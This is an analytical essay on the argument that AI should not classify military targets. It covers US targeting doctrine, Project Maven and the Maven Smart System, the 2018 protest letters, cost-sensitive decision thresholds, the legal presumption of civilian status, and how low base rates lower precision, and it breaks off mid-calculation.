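# Wrong decisions in intelligence and lethal targeting: the error-cost argument against AI classification

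## How armed forces choose targets, and the argument against letting AI classify them

According to the error-cost argument, artificial intelligence (AI) should not make or drive decisions about how to classify possible military targets when a wrong classification kills and nobody can keep the errors rare or reliably catch them. An analyst or a program might classify a truck as a missile launcher or a delivery van, or a man as a fighter or a farmer. Armies made these classifications, and made mistakes, long before they had computers. The dispute over handing part of this work to software became public in 2018, when Google employees, campaigners and academics objected to the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone video. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that US forces used in the war with Iran in 2026.

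### From intelligence to attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US military manual on targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for attack or some other action. NATO doctrine's definition is broader and includes areas, structures, people and groups of people, and the United States has entered a formal reservation to it. Something can be a target under the US definition well before anyone has permission to fire at it.

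The manual describes a cycle of six phases, which may overlap. The commander sets the objectives, the priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. Staff then develop and prioritise targets, match weapons to them and give the commander a list to decide on. Units plan and carry out the attacks, and staff assess the results.

Most of the classifying happens while staff develop targets. Analysts begin with a system, such as an air-defence network or a fuel industry, break it into components and work down to single sites or vehicles. When someone identifies an entity as a potential target, staff open an electronic folder on it for intelligence, planning data and legal information. Once the folder meets a set standard, the entity goes on a list of candidate targets.

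In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the staff have characterised the entity correctly. This is the check aimed most directly at misclassification, but it is optional. The manual reserves it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may have both civilian and military uses, and advises against vetting everything because that would overload the agencies. If the agencies have doubts, the commander does not have to act on them. Next, in validation, a board checks whether the candidate fits the commander's guidance and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire). Military lawyers advise throughout. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. For the remaining targets, specialists choose weapons and estimate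 the harm to civilians, and the commander approves, changes or rejects the prioritised list. The force must confirm the target's identification before attacking.

Much of this scrutiny takes the classification as given. A lawyer who reads in the folder that a building is a barracks can judge whether an attack on a barracks is lawful, but may have no independent information about who is inside. The estimate of civilian harm starts from the same entry. A wrong classification passed review before a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Even the assessment after a strike deals mainly with whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to attack again, so the destruction of a wrongly classified building can go into the record as a success.

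All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target in advance and either schedule an attack or keep one ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These may be known targets that nobody expected to be within reach, or targets that nobody knew about. The steps are find, fix (establish the location and identity), track, target (choose and approve the means of attack), engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence here but accept less detail because there is less time. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew can complete nearly all of these steps with much shorter coordination and approval. People have fewer chances to catch a mistake in that setting, which is also where faster software is most useful to a commander.

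### Four outcomes and a threshold

Whoever or whatever does the classifying, it can come out in four ways.

| | Marked as a target | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| **Real target** | True positive: the force may attack a real target | False negative: a real target goes unnoticed |
| **Not a target** | False positive: the force may attack civilians or a civilian site | True negative: the force leaves it alone |

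The error-cost argument is mostly about false positives. False negatives can kill as well, if the launcher that nobody marked goes on to fire.

Detection software commonly produces a score for each object, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the force treats the object as a target. In an invented example, a drone films 100 trucks, 10 of which are launchers. With a threshold of 0.9, the software marks 6 launchers and 2 ordinary trucks as targets. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds 3 launchers and 13 ordinary trucks. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better detector or more evidence. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, so the same score can be high enough to justify showing someone an advertisement but too low to justify firing a missile.

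US doctrine sets no such number in its account of the targeting cycle, but commanders make the same choice in words when they issue the identification criteria and decide how much risk to accept. Under the manual, for instance, a commander in a major campaign may accept more risk to civilians when attacking weapons of mass destruction than would be acceptable in a limited operation. In the find step, staff sort each detection as a potential target, not a target, or unknown, and they keep looking at the unknowns. Designers can give software a similar band for uncertain cases, but it helps only while there is time for a second look and somebody free to take it.

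### Software that recommends, and weapons that choose

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, but people decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), from the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, draws the same distinction. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides the systems further, into software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and AI inside weapons, including weapons that must finish an attack after losing the link to their operators.

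The same image classifier could be used in an autonomous weapon or a decision support system. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the autonomous weapon may attack the bus, whereas the support system shows the bus to an officer, so any difference in outcome depends on what the officer does. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compared the two kinds of system across the targeting cycle and listed both human–machine interaction and reliability among the sources of unintended harm. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that failures in support software can lead to misidentified targets even where a person remains formally in control.

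How much that person does can vary widely. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes, reports on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. According to the report, users can automate parts of the company's platform to the point where a human operator approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. This is still decision support by the definition above, since a person decides, but very little would have to change for the software to decide instead.

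### What Maven does

The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the project's founding memorandum, set a narrow first task. Drones over Iraq and Syria were collecting more video than analysts could watch, so the new team was to supply computer-vision algorithms that would detect objects, classify them and raise alerts, for use in the campaign against Islamic State. People would label data to train the algorithms, and the team would add the results to existing programmes in 90-day sprints. An early Department of Defense news story put the scope at 38 classes of objects and mentioned millions of hours of video. The plan also included other intelligence work once the video sprints had succeeded.

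Beyond video, the present system draws on satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports, and uses AI to identify potential targets such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report. Reuters had also found that the software uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, so image recognition is no longer its only AI component. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

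The US military has expanded its use of Maven in steps. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over the part that deals with imagery and maps as a "program of record", a programme with its own line in the formal budget. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on that spending from $480 million to $1.3 billion in May 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the whole system become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over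 100,000 in September.

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, ten times what was possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Harper reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These counts don't show how many of the targets an algorithm proposed first, or how many were correctly identified. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that news media reported destroyed civilian facilities and that critics blamed overreliance on AI. Neither the White House's claim nor the critics' is a measured error rate.

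### The four premises

Set out in full, the error-cost argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Errors kill. When a force attacks a person or place that software marked wrongly, people die who were not legitimate targets, and nobody can reverse it.
2. Targets are rare. Real targets are a small share of the people and places that a system searches (a low base rate).
3. Error rates in the field are high, or nobody knows them.
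4. Human review misses errors. The people who check the machine's proposals let too many of the wrong ones through.

Therefore AI should stay out of decisions about whom or what to attack.

The premises depend on one another. Where errors do little harm, as when a shop recommends the wrong book, the other three hardly matter. Rarity matters because every non-target that a system examines is another chance for a false positive. When nearly everyone it examines is harmless, even a low error rate can fill a list with the wrong people. The premise about field error rates matters because a commander can raise the threshold until the risk is acceptable only if somebody knows how often the system is wrong at each setting, in the place and season where the force is using it, against an enemy who hides.

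The fourth premise extends the argument from autonomous weapons to decision support. An autonomous weapon has no reviewer between selection and attack, so a critic of such weapons needs only the other three premises. A critic of Maven must also show that the reviewer fails to catch the machine's errors, because if the reviewer rejected every wrong proposal, those errors would only waste staff time. Critics usually expect reviewers to fail because of automation bias, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automation. The paper distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. An officer makes the first kind of error by approving a wrongly proposed target, and the second by not looking for the school beside the depot because the software didn't flag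 it.

Even if all four premises hold, the argument also has to assume that whatever replaces AI would do less harm, which its supporters often leave unstated. If tired analysts working from the same video make as many mistakes as the software, or more, removing it saves nobody. The argument therefore depends heavily on an empirical comparison of the two.

### The letters of 2018

No single document from the dispute over Google contains the whole argument, but most of the pieces are there.

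The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, made the plainest statement about errors in a letter of 13 March 2018. Google had told reporters that its software only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses". The campaign answered that identifying objects could quickly blur into identifying targets for lethal force. It also quoted Eric Schmidt, who had until recently been executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. At a conference that February, Schmidt had said that such technologies "have serious errors in them" and should not be used for life decisions. He was speaking of fully autonomous weapons, but the campaign applied his point to a programme that still used human analysts.

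About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the Maven contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the text. An executive had assured the employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but they replied that the military could easily use it for those purposes after delivery. They cited moral responsibility, which they said a company cannot outsource, the "potentially lethal outcomes" of the work, and the damage to public trust in Google, but did not mention error rates.

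Researchers followed in May with an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an organisation of academics who study autonomous weapons. It had nearly 300 signatures when The Register covered it in *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign*, and 1,179 by late June. The letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, comes closest to the fourth premise. The researchers wrote that the reports on Maven stressed the human analysts, but that commanders would feel tempted to "attenuate or even remove human review" as they came to see the algorithms as reliable. If so, better software may not solve the problem, because each improvement that makes errors rarer also gives people a reason to look less carefully for the ones that remain.

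Eight years later, nobody has formally removed the reviewer. Doctrine requires a commander's approval, and Palantir insists on it. It is harder to tell from outside whether the review has weakened, but a rate of about 340 targets a day and a platform that users can automate up to the moment of approval are what one would expect if it had.

In its letter, ICRAC connected Maven to "signature strikes", in which US forces attacked people because their pattern of life, seen from the air, suggested they were militants. It also criticized the practice of counting every adult male as a militant. ICRAC argued that these problems "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms" and called for accountability and a better understanding of events on the ground. The argument is fair, though limited. If the people who label the training data count every grown man as a militant, an algorithm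 can reproduce their labels perfectly and still lead to missile strikes on farmers. Casilli (2018), one of the signatories, reported in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that Google then published principles that at the time ruled out AI weapons but left room for other military work.

### Three other arguments

People who object to AI in targeting often make several arguments at once, as the letters did. Three of these are easy to confuse with the error-cost argument, and imagining a machine that never misclassifies anyone helps separate them from it.

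The error-cost argument would not apply to a machine that made no errors, but the dignity argument still would. It holds that having a machine select a human being for death wrongs that person, because no one has weighed that person's life. This is as true of a correctly identified enemy soldier as of a bystander. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* also separates the two subjects, with data problems and malfunctions under one heading and "humanity in warfare and systematic killing" under another.

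The responsibility argument is that when software contributes to an unlawful killing, blame is divided among the commander, the operator and the developer until nobody can fairly answer for it. The argument depends on some wrongful deaths, so a perfect classifier would remove many of its cases, but a single unexplained strike is enough to raise it. Its remedy also differs from that of the error-cost argument. A legislature could settle who is responsible by making the approving commander liable for every strike. The software would still misidentify as many buildings, though fear of liability might make commanders check its results more carefully.

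The escalation argument is that forces able to detect and strike within minutes may turn a crisis into a war before political leaders can stop it. Errors can add to this risk, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of autonomous patrols that escalate on ambiguous signals without human authorisation. But two sides with flawless classifiers could also escalate, because each could hit real targets faster than anyone could negotiate.

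The error-cost argument therefore depends more on evidence than the other arguments do. Better sensors, honest field testing or a working review process could each weaken it, and a poor record can strengthen it. It is also the least specific to machines. In the signature strikes that troubled the researchers in 2018, people watched screens and inferred guilt from patterns. If those people were wrong often enough and nobody caught their errors, the same four premises would count against them too.

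## What a wrong decision costs in targeting, advertising and games

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise of the error-cost argument, that errors kill, but it is less clear what follows from it. Surgeons and pharmacists also make fatal mistakes, and hospitals set standards for them and keep treating patients. To derive a rule about who or what may classify targets from the harm mistakes do, one first has to work out how sure anyone should be before acting. That depends on how much harm is done by wrongly firing and by wrongly holding fire.

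### The threshold formula

Computer scientists had a standard way of handling this long before the dispute over Maven. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with one cost for each combination of decision and fact. For an attack it looks like this:

| | Really a target | Not a target |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 0 | C_FP, the cost of a false positive |
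| **Hold fire** | C_FN, the cost of a false negative | 0 |

The zeros for correct decisions are a convention. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding or subtracting the same amount throughout a column never changes which decision has the lower cost, so each mistake can be measured against the right decision in the same column. The costs don't have to be money, and Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

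Let p be the probability that the truck on the screen is a missile launcher. Attacking is a mistake only if the truck is something else, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake only if the truck is a launcher, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so 9 and 1 give the same threshold as 900 and 100. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which is also the default in ordinary classifiers. Ling and Sheng point out that such classifiers implicitly treat all mistakes as equally bad. An engineer who left that default in a targeting system would have weighted a wrongful killing the same as a missed target, perhaps without noticing.

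### An advertisement and a strike

In an invented example, a shop loses 1 unit when it shows an advertisement to someone who ignores it, and 100 units when it fails to show it to someone who would have bought. The threshold for showing the advertisement is therefore a 1/101 chance of buying, or about 1 percent. For a customer with a 2 percent chance, the expected loss is 0.98 units if the shop shows the advertisement and 2 units if it doesn't. The shop should show it, even though 98 in 100 such customers will ignore it.

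Now suppose a commander counts a wrongful killing as 9 and a missed target as 1. The threshold for attacking is then 9/10. If the truck has an 80 percent chance of being a launcher, attacking has an expected cost of 1.8 and holding fire 0.8, so the commander should hold fire even though the truck is probably a target. Elkan gives a similar civilian example, in which a bank rationally declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

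| Decision (invented costs) | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an advertisement | 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| Strike, both mistakes equal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Strike, wrongful killing nine times worse | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Strike, wrongful killing 99 times worse | 99 | 1 | 99% |

A ratio of nine to one is not very strict, because one in ten of the strikes that only just reach 90 percent hits the wrong people. Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, considered a system that is right 90 percent of the time and called 10 mistakes in 100 missile launches disastrous. She was working for a company that sells AI software to the military, so she had no general objection to the technology. Anyone who agrees with her has to count a wrongful killing as more than nine times as bad as a missed target. People who dislike putting a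 value on a life can start from the error rate they would accept and work out the ratio from that. Accepting one wrong strike in 100 at the margin implies a ratio of 99 to 1, and accepting one in 1,000 implies 999 to 1.

In most textbook examples, by contrast, a miss is worse than a false alarm. Ling and Sheng use cancer, where a missed case may kill the patient, and a passenger with a bomb, where searching an innocent traveller does little harm compared with letting the bomber board. A low threshold makes sense in both cases because what people are looking for is rare and dangerous to miss. Military targets are also rare, and some are very dangerous to miss, but after a positive result the airport guard opens a bag, whereas the missile crew kills whoever is in the truck.

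The consequences of a wrong decision therefore depend on what action follows a positive result. If a positive result only sends a drone back for a second look, the consequences resemble those at the airport, and a threshold of 5 percent may be high enough. If it leads straight to an attack, 95 percent may be too low. A supplier cannot tell a commander what threshold a detection system should use without knowing what the force will do with the detections.

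### What the table leaves out

The formula assumes that a force must choose between two actions at a single moment, but a force can often wait. That option matters because staff who fail to strike a launcher may find it again the next day, but they cannot undo a driver's death if they strike a delivery van by mistake.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the truck has a 92 percent chance of being a launcher and the costs are still 9 and 1. That probability is above the threshold, and attacking has a lower expected cost (0.72) than letting the truck go for good (0.92). But suppose a ground team could settle the question within an hour, with a 10 percent chance that the truck escapes first. Waiting then has an expected cost of only 0.092, the chance that the truck is a launcher and gets away, which is about an eighth of the expected cost of attacking at once. When waiting is possible,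 a probability above the threshold is no reason to fire now. The formula alone fits only cases where the chance to attack will not come again, and a commander under pressure may overestimate how often that happens.

A second omission is who bears the harm of an error. Elkan recommends measuring every cost and benefit from one baseline, the position of the agent before the decision. This suits the shop, which pays for the wasted advertisement and keeps the profit from the sale. In a strike, the armed force makes the decision, and the farmer in the truck does not belong to that force. He gains nothing when the software is right about other trucks, and his death counts in the table only as much as the force decides. Some civilians do benefit, such as those in the town that the launcher would have hit, but they are usually not the people who risk being mistaken for a launcher crew. Unlike a patient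 who accepts a risky operation, the farmer does not stand to gain from the risk and cannot refuse it.

The formula also requires the probability p, but software only produces a score. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, setting the threshold from the cost ratio works in theory if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. In a calibrated model, 90 percent of the cases scored at 90 percent are positive. Many models are not calibrated. Elkan described a common type of classifier that usually ranks cases in the right order but tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1. With such a system, a score of 0.95 on a truck might correspond to a real probability of 0.7. Engineers can avoid this problem by testing different thresholds on cases whose true class they know, a method that Ling and Sheng call empirical thresholding. A force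 can use this method for strikes only if it finds out what it actually hit.

### Clicks, replays and bombed buildings

An advertising company finds out quickly whether its estimates were right. If its model predicts a 2 percent click rate for a group of customers, but showing them an advertisement a million times brings 12,000 clicks, the company knows the true rate was nearer 1.2 percent and can correct the model. It can also show some advertisements at random to learn about customers the model would have passed over. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) names online advertising as one of the few industries that have fundamentally reorganised around automated prediction.

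Games are easier still. Lindsay notes that a program learning a video game has a clear goal, to win by getting the most points, and millions of earlier games to learn from. The rules stay fixed, and every game ends with an undisputed result. Losing does almost no harm, and developers can restart the program from the same position as often as they like, so it can learn from its mistakes.

In targeting, people are more likely to notice one kind of mistake than the other. Analysts may learn of a launcher they missed when it fires. After a force wrongly bombs a house, it may take an investigator, a journalist or a relative to establish who was inside. A commander who adjusts the threshold for striking in response to known mistakes will therefore see a larger share of the missed targets than of the wrongful strikes, and will tend to lower it. The shop has roughly the reverse problem, since it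 sees every ignored advertisement but not the sales it missed. Its random showings fix that cheaply, but a force cannot fire at random trucks to find out what they were.

Small samples also make the error rate harder to estimate. Suppose investigators establish the truth about 100 strikes and find that 90 hit real targets. If those strikes were a random sample, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent, which is a less precise estimate than the advertising company gets in an afternoon. That range runs from about 5 correct strikes for each wrong one to about 17.

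The problem is older than machine learning. Lindsay retells the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use, and that its designers had to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change at the time of an attack. Military software, he wrote, became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

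Lindsay acknowledges that Parnas had an earlier kind of AI in mind and that present techniques seem less brittle, but he thinks the difficulty remains because war is still as complex. The comparison with targeting is only partly fair, because a bombing campaign that lasts 38 days, as the one against Iran did, leaves plenty of time to update software. But engineers may lack a list of the strikes that went wrong. Forces can generate some of the missing data beforehand by filming their own vehicles on training ranges, though Lindsay expects systems trained this way to encounter many surprises in combat. Much of the gap between advertising and war comes from what armies choose to investigate, and they could narrow it by sending people to bombed sites or taking residents' reports seriously.

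Lindsay's own article contains a counterargument. He goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war. The exception is tolerance for error. Bombs miss and civilians die in every war, he writes, and most commanders accept some error as part of fighting. If so, war might suit imperfect software better than the first premise of the error-cost argument suggests. Lindsay adds that the tolerance varies, and is much lower for a hostage rescue or anything involving nuclear weapons. But he is describing the commander's tolerance. Armies' past acceptance of wrongful killings is evidence of the value they have assigned to C_FP, which critics of AI targeting think was already too low.

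### Prediction and judgment

Deciding how much each kind of error matters is a separate task from estimating p. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information from the available data, from judgment, which specifies the payoffs. They count image recognition, translation, targeted advertising and victory at Go as successes of prediction. Lindsay later illustrates the distinction with a weather forecast. Software can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much one minds getting wet (C_FN) and how much one dislikes carrying an umbrella on a dry day (C_FP).

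Better software may improve the prediction of how likely the truck is to be a launcher. But deciding how much worse it is to kill a van driver than to let a launcher go is a matter of judgment, which more drone video won't settle. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat setting objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement, as the fullest example of judgment in war, and they expect AI to help little with it.

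They also explain that an organisation can automate a whole decision if people can state the payoffs precisely in advance, because a machine can then apply one judgment to thousands of cases. If the payoffs depend on the details of each case, somebody has to judge each one. The shop can set its error costs for advertising once a quarter, but in targeting the cost of a false positive changes with place and time. Wrongly striking an empty warehouse at night is a very different mistake from striking it when workers are sheltering inside. Elkan already allowed for costs that vary from case to case, such as the size of a card payment. But the bank can see the size of the payment in the transaction, whereas the force may not know the workers are there.

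Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether the data are plentiful and whether the judgment is well defined. Logistics meets both conditions. They use the term "automation risk" for cases where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and they place targeting error here because a machine with precise instructions and unreliable information may fire on civilians or friendly troops. For intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but the judgments are difficult, they recommend that people work with machines and put much effort into guiding and auditing them.

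Targeting, at least when the target is a person, arguably belongs in the worst category, where data is poor and judgment is difficult. An order to destroy launchers sets a clear goal, but an order to attack fighters and spare the farmers who feed them requires someone to decide what makes a man a fighter, which sensors don't record. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) concluded that war may lack both good data and clear judgment, and that relying more on AI would make people more important. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) takes a similar view of intelligence warning. He expects AI to improve short-term forecasts but thinks nobody can rely on it for judgment.

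Since Goldfarb and Lindsay first wrote, language models have entered targeting software, and they can write a paragraph weighing a wrongful death against a missed launcher as fluently as a staff officer can. This makes prediction and judgment harder to tell apart in practice, but the distinction still holds, because a ratio that a model picked up from its training text is still somebody's valuation, and no commander has adopted it.

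### Acting under doubt

The law leaves only part of this judgment to the commander. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* pairs this with the doubt rule for objects in Article 52(3). Under a literal reading, any doubt would rule out an attack, and since p is never quite 1, a force could never attack anyone.

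States don't read the rule that way. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), by Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, compares their positions. One state declared when it ratified the treaty that the rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the facts reasonably available. Another protects people until its forces are sure they aren't civilians, though the same passage of its manual cites a court judgment based on reasonableness. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ties doubt to the level of certainty people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan find general agreement that the presumption exists in customary law and that an attacker doesn't need absolute conviction, but little agreement beyond that.

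Another state's position is close to a verbal version of the threshold formula. If doubt remains after all feasible precautions, its forces must weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. On that reading, the required certainty falls as the target becomes more dangerous, and a programmer could write the rule as a formula with C_FN as an input. On the stricter readings, a person's protection doesn't depend on how much the attacker stands to lose by leaving him alone, so software would need a minimum certainty that no value of C_FN could lower.

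Legal scholars disagree about who should bear the risk when a person's status is unclear. According to Radončić and Stanley-Ryan, Michael Schmitt argues that if civilians choose to act in a way that creates doubt about whether they are taking part in the fighting, the attacker could presume that they are. Yoram Dinstein says that enemy soldiers can hardly be blamed for misreading someone who carries weapons in a conflict zone. Nils Melzer replies, in effect, that the doubt often arises from where people happen to be, for instance when they approach a checkpoint. Melzer's point is stronger when software infers status from movement. A driver who takes the only road past a militia's house hasn't chosen to create doubt, but the system still gets a data point from his trip, and he can't know that he should have avoided giving it one.

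The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and its position on the presumption of civilian status has changed. According to Lawfare, the 2016 version of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* notes that the earlier text did rule out attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative considerations, but also held that a presumption would demand more certainty than the realities of war allow. The July 2023 version instead requires decision-makers to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense added that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

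The new presumption of civilian status has no numerical threshold. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a lawyer who had advised on targeting under the older guidance objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that the manual doesn't specify what degree of certainty overcomes it. An experienced officer can perhaps work with a standard that vague, but an engineer can't, because detection software needs a cut-off. Whoever chooses that cut-off will settle a question that the Pentagon's lawyers left open.

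The standard also depends on the people who enforce it. The Hill reports that military lawyers review whether the targets of US Africa Command's deliberate strikes are lawful combatants. Defensive strikes, a separate category, are limited to cases where US or partner forces are in imminent danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed three senior military lawyers, whom he described as potential "roadblocks" to a commander-in-chief's orders. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses him of deliberately weakening the protections that keep operations within the law, including by abolishing teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy group, and Hegseth would describe his aims differently. But if fewer people are left to question a strike, the amount of doubt needed to stop it can change without anyone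 amending the manual.

### Missed targets kill too

Defenders of AI targeting can accept all of this and still object that the error-cost argument includes deaths from mistaken strikes but leaves out deaths from missed targets. A launcher that analysts miss may fire on a block of flats. If software finds launchers that people overlook, keeping it out also causes deaths.

The objection is a good one, and it can lower the threshold for firing a long way. If the truck is either a van with one driver or a launcher that will kill 20 people, and each life counts equally, then C_FP is 1, C_FN is 20, and the threshold drops to 1/21, or just under 5 percent. The formula then implies that the commander should fire at a truck that is 95 percent likely to be a delivery van. Few people would accept that, and the stricter readings of the rule of doubt forbid it.

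Part of the answer is that 20 is too high. C_FN, the cost of a missed target, should count only the harm that the attack would actually have prevented. The launcher might never have fired, air defences might have stopped the missile, or the force might have had another shot. If those possibilities leave only a 1 in 10 chance of the 20 deaths, C_FN falls to 2 and the threshold rises to a third. For a single suspected fighter asleep at home, an immediate attack may prevent very little harm, and the threshold would then be correspondingly high. The rest of the answer is moral. Many people hold that killing an innocent driver is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing, and that the driver's protection shouldn't shrink because strangers are in danger. They would set C_FP higher, or refuse to let the threshold fall below some minimum whatever the calculation gives.

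The error costs give no reason to exclude AI in particular. Whatever their values, they set a threshold for the probability p, and that threshold is the same whether p came from a neural network or a person. On cost alone, a system that reliably cleared it would be as acceptable as a person who did. Setting C_FP so high that only certainty is enough would exclude the software, but it would also exclude every human decision to attack, which makes it an argument against air strikes in general.

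Practical guidance on AI is conditional in the same way. Bellotti advises against using AI where the tolerance for risk is lower than the technology's current accuracy, which would allow its use once accuracy improves. In *AI Fails*, a guide from the research organisation MITRE, Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020) tell developers to ask whether they should build or deploy a system at all if it could cause physical harm, but leave the answer open.

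Bellotti also suggests an "error budget", the number of errors a force can make in a period before its mission is in danger. This accounts for total errors, which a threshold for single decisions does not. If a force with faster software strikes ten times as many targets at the same error rate, it wrongly kills ten times as many people, even though every strike passed the same test. At 340 targets a day, the pace the Pentagon reported for Iran, a hypothetical error rate of 10 percent would mean 34 wrong targets. A defender can reply that the force also destroyed 306 real ones, which may have shortened the war.

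A critic who wants to exclude AI also needs the premises about field error rates and human review, and evidence that people working without the software would do less harm. The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the trucks, houses and people under surveillance are targets. By Bayes' rule, that share can be far below 90 percent even for a very good detector when real targets are rare.

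## Why a search for rare targets flags mostly the wrong people

Improving a detector doesn't change the base rate, which is the share of people in the search area who are actual targets. When that share is low, even a much improved detector can flag mostly the wrong people.

### One detector, two places

A hypothetical detector finds 90 percent of launchers and wrongly marks 1 percent of other vehicles. A drone carries it over a military depot with 1,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. The detector marks 90 launchers and 9 of the 900 other vehicles. Of the 99 vehicles it marks, 90 are launchers, so its precision is 91 percent.

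The next day the drone films a city with 100,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers. The software marks 9 of the launchers and about 1,000 cars, vans and buses. Its precision is now below 1 percent, although the software has not changed.

For the general case, let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of real targets that the system marks) and f the false-positive rate. Among N vehicles, the system marks N × b × d real targets and N × (1 − b) × f others. N cancels out, which leaves

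precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, which compare the number of targets with the number of non-targets. Before the search, the odds that a vehicle in the depot is a launcher are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The detector marks a launcher 90 times as often as it marks anything else (90 percent against 1 percent), and this factor, d / f, is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says

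posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In the depot, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 90 gives odds of 10 to 1, which is the same 91 percent. In the city, the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000, so multiplying by 90 gives odds of about 9 to 1,000.

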